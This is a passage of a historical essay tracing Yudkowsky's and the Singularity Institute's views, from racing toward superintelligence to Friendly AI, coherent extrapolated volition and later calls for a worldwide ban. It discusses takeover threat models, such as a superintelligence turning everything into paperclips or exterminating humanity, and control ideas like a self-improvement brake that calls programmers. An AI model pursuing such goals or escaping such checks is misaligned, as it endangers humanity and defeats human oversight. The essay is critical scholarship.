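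A longer version of the announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, says that the staff were analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and starting to persuade other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. The Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond human level. The Institute's researchers were therefore worried about how AI might behave while also wanting to
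 build the first superhuman AI themselves.

### Creating Friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated the design of an AI's goals as a technical task. The Institute published the treatise, which is nearly 300 pages long, on 15 June 2001. Under Solidarity he had written that intelligence can have a conscience, but he now wrote that AI "can be given a conscience", which means that someone has to provide it. He warned that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large, and cited a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct.

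Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions, once it can make plans in the real world, benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out any method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because an AI that keeps improving itself will outgrow such a method. He also rejected unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because he thought programmers would already have failed if the AI stopped wanting to be Friendly.

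Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would help correct its programmers' mistakes. It would treat what they told it about Friendliness as evidence, much like data from its senses, rather than as a final definition. If they had unknowingly passed on a prejudice, the AI could test the belief and discard it, or find the fault in its own source code and remove it.

Yudkowsky also described a brake on the AI's self-improvement. The AI would count the improvements it made while no programmer was watching. After 50,000, the value it placed on further growth would fall from, say, +1,000 to −100, and it would call the programmers. If it somehow passed 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000 and the AI would stop everything until they arrived. He still wanted this supervised growth to be fast, so that a project that ignored Friendliness could not overtake it.

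The treatise also contains a new argument for speed that doesn't assume a superintelligence will be ethical by nature. Yudkowsky expected computing power to keep growing, and the more of it researchers have, the less clever they need to be to build an AI. But more computing power does not obviously make it easier to make an AI Friendly. So the longer people wait, the more likely it is that someone who could never solve Friendliness will build an AI, perhaps even by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should be built soon after computers first became powerful enough for it.

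Yudkowsky did not think safety would slow a project down much. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a rival that skipped it would gain little. This would change if computing power became so abundant that projects could evolve an AI by trial and error. He thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

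This is a better argument than the one in Solidarity, because it allows for a superintelligence that turns out badly. Its weak point is the claim that waiting doesn't help. Faster computers may not make Friendliness easier, but years of research might, and Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory with time and experience. The case for waiting depends on whether the theory would improve faster than computers put AI within reach of careless people. He had no measurements of either rate, and his estimate of a tenth was a prediction from the theory.

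### Relinquishment and regulation

Yudkowsky's policy advice hardly changed. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged people in *Wired* to give up the most dangerous new technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky thought humanity was not united enough to do this, and said that anyone who disagreed should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons. If most countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving until a country outside the ban could build it, then a small group, and finally a lone programmer.

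Yudkowsky thought fear led people to misjudge the odds. They might reject a policy with a definite 20 percent risk of extinction in favor of one with a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk. The second policy's total risk is 85.5 percent, more than four times as high. But Yudkowsky made up these numbers, and the example supports building AI only if the real risk of building it is much lower than the risk of trying to stop.

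Yudkowsky also opposed regulation. He expected Congress or a committee of elderly scientists to require whatever sounded safest, such as Asimov's laws, and he doubted that any court could check whether an AI was really Friendly. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to work out how to make AI Friendly. This is optimistic, since being good at building an AI does not make someone willing to spend time on its safety. His alternative to regulation was "selective support", choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding it up. He described this as essentially the Institute's strategy.

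### As soon and as safely as possible

In his FAQ, Worley wrote that Singularitarians hoped to bring about the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", because it would save millions of lives. He thought the chance of disaster would be high if anyone built a superintelligence right away, since nobody had experience writing a general intelligence, let alone a Friendly one. But he expected the danger to fall considerably within a few years.

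Worley saw no conflict because he thought the same research would bring the Singularity closer and make it safer. That holds only if work on Friendliness keeps up with work on intelligence. If building the AI turns out to be easier than making it Friendly, a group has to choose between finishing soon and finishing safely, and his formula gives no basis for choosing. He also thought any serious project would easily avoid some of the dangers. His example was an AI that was told to love its creator and turned the universe into copies of that person.

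### Did the Principles shape the Institute?

The Principles and the Institute's early publications share many ideas, but this is only weak evidence that the Principles influenced the publications, because Yudkowsky wrote most of both. For example, his opposition to relinquishing AI in 2001 resembles the principle of Nonsuppression, but he could have reached the same view without having written the Principles.

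*Creating Friendly AI*, an official publication of the Institute, describes the future Yudkowsky hoped for in nearly the same words as he used under Apotheosis in the Principles. Both passages describe "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures" as too small to want. It is less clear which passage he wrote first, because he revised the Principles only a day after he released the first public version of *Creating Friendly AI*.

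The Plan is more likely than the Principles to have influenced the Institute. In it, Yudkowsky proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, explained how to fund it and described its first projects. Seven months later an organisation of that name existed, and a year after that it launched Flare. Yudkowsky wrote the Principles to define a movement, which he kept separate from the Institute. The Institute later hosted the Singularitarian mailing list on its website, but according to Timelines the list's page told readers to regard the list as under Yudkowsky's personal control.

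## What did Yudkowsky and others later give up?

Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligence would have good values no matter who built it, and so lost his main reason for wanting one as soon as possible. Many years later he also stopped opposing bans on dangerous technologies. He still hoped for greater-than-human intelligence and believed in a duty to act. Other people dropped different parts of the Principles. Ray Kurzweil, for example, left the duty to act out of his definition of a Singularitarian.

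### From fallback plan to full stop

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical essays in September 2008. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled that from 1996 to 2000 he had wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", and had been willing to try improvised heuristics, evolved programs and open-source development all at once. He began to work on an AI's goals only as a fallback, in case life "turns out to be meaningless". In the Principles, he had hoped for an "ultimate good", an objectively correct morality, and said he would choose Apotheosis if none existed. He had assumed that a superintelligence would discover the correct morality by itself, so programmers would have to supply goals only if there was none to discover.

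The fallback let Yudkowsky doubt his old view gradually. He could admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, and then 20 percent, without rethinking his plans. He dropped the open-source project, but he still planned to start coding as soon as the Institute had the money, and he responded to the new danger by reusing his old arguments against banning technology. He later thought he should have stopped and started over from scratch.

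According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story Yudkowsky never finished finally changed his mind. In 2002 he had been writing about how evolution produced human intelligence, and he thought of natural selection and intelligence as opposites. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his plans for AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design was probably too difficult for engineers, because they would not understand what they were putting together. Then, for his story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. With three examples instead of two, he could see that each was an optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

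An AI of this kind has a model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. Suppose it can take action A, with a 90 percent chance of a flourishing humanity and a 10 percent chance of a planet covered in paperclips, or action B, with the odds reversed. If it scores flourishing at 1 and paperclips at 0, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.1, so it chooses A. If the scores were swapped, it would choose B. A more intelligent machine might find actions that work 99 percent of the time, but its intelligence would only make it better at reaching whichever outcome it scores higher. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had recommended the same calculation to human activists without noticing what it implied about machines.

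Yudkowsky reexamined the AI he had designed in the 1990s and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within its reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In Solidarity, he had preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon because a superintelligence could have a conscience. But if that conscience depends on what programmers put in, a superintelligence built in a hurry may lack one and so be a superweapon itself.

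A commenter called Roko objected that human minds do not work like this, and that nobody had shown that self-improving minds would come to work that way. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. The objection bears on how likely a bad outcome is, but it does not support the argument for speed, which holds only if nearly every superintelligence turns out well. In these essays, Yudkowsky mostly took for granted that only a tiny fraction of possible designs would have good goals.

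In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated the realisation to late 2002 and wrote that he then knew he had to stop. He meant admitting that he wasn't ready to write code and finding out what he did not know before building anything, not giving up on AI. He explained that this was hard to say because people in the field respect someone who has code, or who claims to need only funding.

He also rejected his earlier argument that a project which slows down for safety will lose to projects that don't care about it. He now saw that he "was not being graded on a curve". The best project available could still kill everyone, and if two projects would both do so, it hardly matters which finishes first. He concluded that he should have refused to go on until he knew it was safe, as he would on a path that might contain a landmine. But this comparison leaves out his original reason for hurrying.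 Someone under fire may be right to cross a minefield, and in 2000 he had thought that nanotechnology put humanity in that kind of danger.

The Institute's next steps fit his account. According to Timelines, he wrote in April 2003 that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. The book plan probably grew into the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that includes the 2008 essays.

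### When did he change his mind?

The essays are poor evidence about dates. Yudkowsky admitted that he was unsure of the order or year of the events, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. One commenter thought most of them had happened about a year earlier, and remembered being intensely relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

In 2004, Yudkowsky had given an earlier date, writing that he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and could not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He was born on 11 September 1979, so he must have acknowledged it by early September 2000, at most about six weeks after he co-founded the Institute. The journalist Keach Hagey wrote in Wired in May 2025 that Yudkowsky first became worried within eight months of the founding, or by March 2001.

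These dates are easier to reconcile if he changed his mind in stages. By about 2000 he accepted that an AI's goals might need work, and he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* with that view. He concluded only later, probably in 2002, that his earlier plan would certainly have failed. The evidence is firmer that he had finished changing his mind by the end of 2004. In a mailing-list message that December, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

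Yudkowsky later advised visitors to his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happened to have the same name. That includes all of the Principles, which he last revised in April 2001.

### Globalism and coherent extrapolated volition

Once Yudkowsky thought programmers had to choose an AI's goals, he needed to say which goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions, and act on that.

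Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He called Fred's choice of box A a "decision" and box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would ask for box B if he knew the facts. The AI would predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

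The predictions could go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky named three quantities for the AI to track. "Spread" is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI would act where clear wishes agreed. It would weigh the strength and consistency of a preference as well as the number of people who held it, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

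The proposal takes Globalism further than the Principles did. In 2000, a Singularitarian only had to be willing to share the fate of the majority, whatever it was. Under the proposal, everyone's wishes would help decide that fate, and Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anybody else. He had also stopped accepting that a superintelligence might be right to exterminate humanity. The AI would have to take into account the wish of billions of people to go on living.

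His argument for including everyone was partly strategic. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to worry about their own mistakes and asked what they would advise an atheist American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would not be useful, so they would have to recommend something general, such as consulting an improved version of all humanity. They should then follow the same advice themselves. If every careful project did this, none would have much reason to fight over who built the AI.

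The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that the parties trust the extrapolation. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers' definition of volition might have a huge effect on the result, and wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". The proposal also answers only part of Carrico's later complaint about removing such choices from public dispute. The AI would shut down if it found that people's extrapolated wishes were against it, so humanity could reject it, but only after someone had built it.

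Yudkowsky treated the plan as provisional. He found some of it obsolete within two days of writing it, and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He no longer put speed above everything else, but he still hoped to finish before anyone else "throws something together". He repeated his warning that growing computing power helps careless builders but not careful ones.

### Kurzweil's Singularitarians

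Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and bestselling author, brought the Singularity to a much larger audience, and Yudkowsky was complaining about him as early as June 2002. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil, who based his forecast on long-term trends in technology, believed in "the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil treated every suggestion that people should act as an attack on this forecast, because if individuals could speed up the Singularity or make it safer, it could also come late or go wrong.

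Yudkowsky also doubted that he and Kurzweil were talking about the same event. He had heard Kurzweil predict superhuman AI in 2029 and then say that the Singularity would start to outrun human comprehension in 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to stay on course. For Yudkowsky, the whole point was that smarter minds would change the rate of progress. He thought Kurzweil was "a man with an idea" and not yet a man with a cause, but that he probably did some good by accident, because people who searched for the word "Singularity" might find the Institute.

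This is only Yudkowsky's account of Kurzweil's views, but Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* supports the main complaint. It has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", as steven0461 and colleagues note, and Kurzweil counted as a singularitarian anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This is close to the Extropians' 1991 definition, which required only belief. Yudkowsky's suggestion that activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians" makes sense as a reaction to this kind of usage.

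The confusion lasted until at least 2008, when a conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because the interviewer had taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. The interviewer admits this at the start of Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

### Treder's objections

The confusion also affected the movement's critics. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) defined singularitarianism using a statement by "one of its leading advocates" that the Singularity is possible and desirable. Mike Treder, a transhumanist, was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the think tank that published the piece. He thought it imprudent to call an event good when its own supporters admitted how little they knew about it. He also thought it "hopelessly hubristic" to believe that anyone could manage it for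 friendliness, since people had never prevented the harmful use of any major technology. He saw technocracy in the suggestion that a few clever people should solve the problem without interference from democrats or regulators.

One commenter replied that Treder was relying on an outdated declaration from Yudkowsky's teens, and that Treder contradicted himself by blaming the same people for assuming that the Singularity would be good and for claiming that careful work could make it good. The reply is correct about the Institute in 2009, which had long since stopped assuming a good outcome. But another commenter pointed out that far more people had learned of the Singularity from Kurzweil than from the Institute, and that most enthusiasts had not yet realised, as Yudkowsky had, that it was stupid to be uncritical. Treder's remarks about optimism were fair to those enthusiasts.

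The charges of hubris and technocracy apply better to the Institute. Treder also expected some kind of discontinuity, probably before 2100, and wanted people to try to influence it, but he doubted that they could keep complete control. Yudkowsky shared some of this doubt, which is why he wanted an AI that would correct its makers' mistakes, but he did plan for a small group to build it.

Opinion at the Institute on regulation was already changing. Michael Anissimov, its media director, answered in the comments that most of its supporters did not oppose every form of policy. As evidence, he cited a recent conference talk by Carl Shulman, an Institute intern, on arms control and an intelligence explosion.

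### The Institute's mission and name

The Institute began with the mission of creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007, according to Timelines, it changed the mission on its tax forms to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and building up a community of researchers. Yudkowsky had resolved to stop, but the Institute as a whole still planned to build AI. In 2008 it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, a project to write a general AI, whose leader, Ben Goertzel, served as the Institute's director of research.

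Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the Institute had moved away from OpenCog. The mission adopted that year was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. In 2013 the Institute rewrote its mission again, this time to use research, publicity and advice to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Building such an intelligence came last on the list, to be done "as necessary", which allowed for somebody else to build it.

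The Institute changed its name at the same time. From 2006 it had run the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference where Kurzweil and many others spoke. In December 2012, Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the Summit. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, and that April it announced that it would do less public outreach and focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI. By August, Singularity University was also running singularity.org, which the Institute had used the year before.

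### From Nonsuppression to a ban

Yudkowsky kept his opposition to regulation much longer than his belief in speed. In 2008 he still thought that technology's defenders were more or less right about the harm regulation does, and he doubted that a government could do anything sensible about Friendly AI. But by then he had equally little faith in science or private industry.

By 2023 he had reversed himself. That March he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In the Asterisk magazine article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes him as supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that develop AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

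Yudkowsky could change his policy to favor a ban without deciding that bans work well. In his own example from 2001, accepting a 20 percent risk of extinction was better than a long shot at complete safety. If building a superintelligence with present knowledge is almost certain to kill everyone, the 20 percent rises to nearly 100, and even a ban that is unlikely to work becomes the better bet.

His old practical objections to delay still need an answer, however. He had warned that delay would require coercion and drive research into secrecy, and he now accepts the coercion. Secrecy is a smaller problem as long as advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. It would become serious if better computers eventually let a small group build AI, as he predicted in 2001.

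Yudkowsky has not given up his original hope for smarter-than-human intelligence. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, and that it wanted humanity to build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Yudkowsky now meets only part of the definition of a Singularitarian in the Principles, because he thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable but works to prevent it for now.

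### The TESCREAL dispute

The 2024 statement is important evidence for the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who coined "TESCREAL". The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded), effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build general AI is rooted in eugenics.

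In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres applied the argument to the 2025 book. Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding from readers that they oppose superintelligence only for now, and of caring about humanity mainly as a source of superior successors. The strongest evidence comes from Yudkowsky himself, who told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, and was worried that "the organism won't be better". In another conversation he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, though he added that nobody faces this choice.

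Brennan replies that the label is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree completely about whether to delay AI, but both expect minds descended from humanity to spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all, and treats philosophers' thought experiments as plans. Brennan also points out that Torres wants a moratorium on AI research too, perhaps a permanent one, but does not explain how to enforce it without the threat of force.

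The meaning of "Singularitarian" has also changed again in this dispute. Brennan defines Singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. By that definition, someone who dreads the event and campaigns against it is a Singularitarian, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant in 2000.

Some of Torres's charges fit the Principles better than Yudkowsky's later views. Torres writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which was true of Yudkowsky in 2000 but is hard to reconcile with their call for an indefinite halt. Yudkowsky was willing to see humanity replaced then, and he still is under some conditions. In the Principles, he suggested that people might embrace the "Shiva-Singularity", which would exterminate them, and he assumed that whatever came next would be better. His acceptance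 now depends on what the successors are like.

The charge of eugenics is weaker against the Principles. Eugenicists rank people and want to decide who has children, whereas Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to affect everyone alike and rejected scenarios in which a person's fate depended on native intelligence. The charge is stronger against a later remark, quoted by Torres, in which Yudkowsky wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. Here he does rank kinds of people by their abilities. But in the same conversation he saw a case for letting people already alive refuse any upgrade to their brains, so the remark does not show that he wants to get rid of them.
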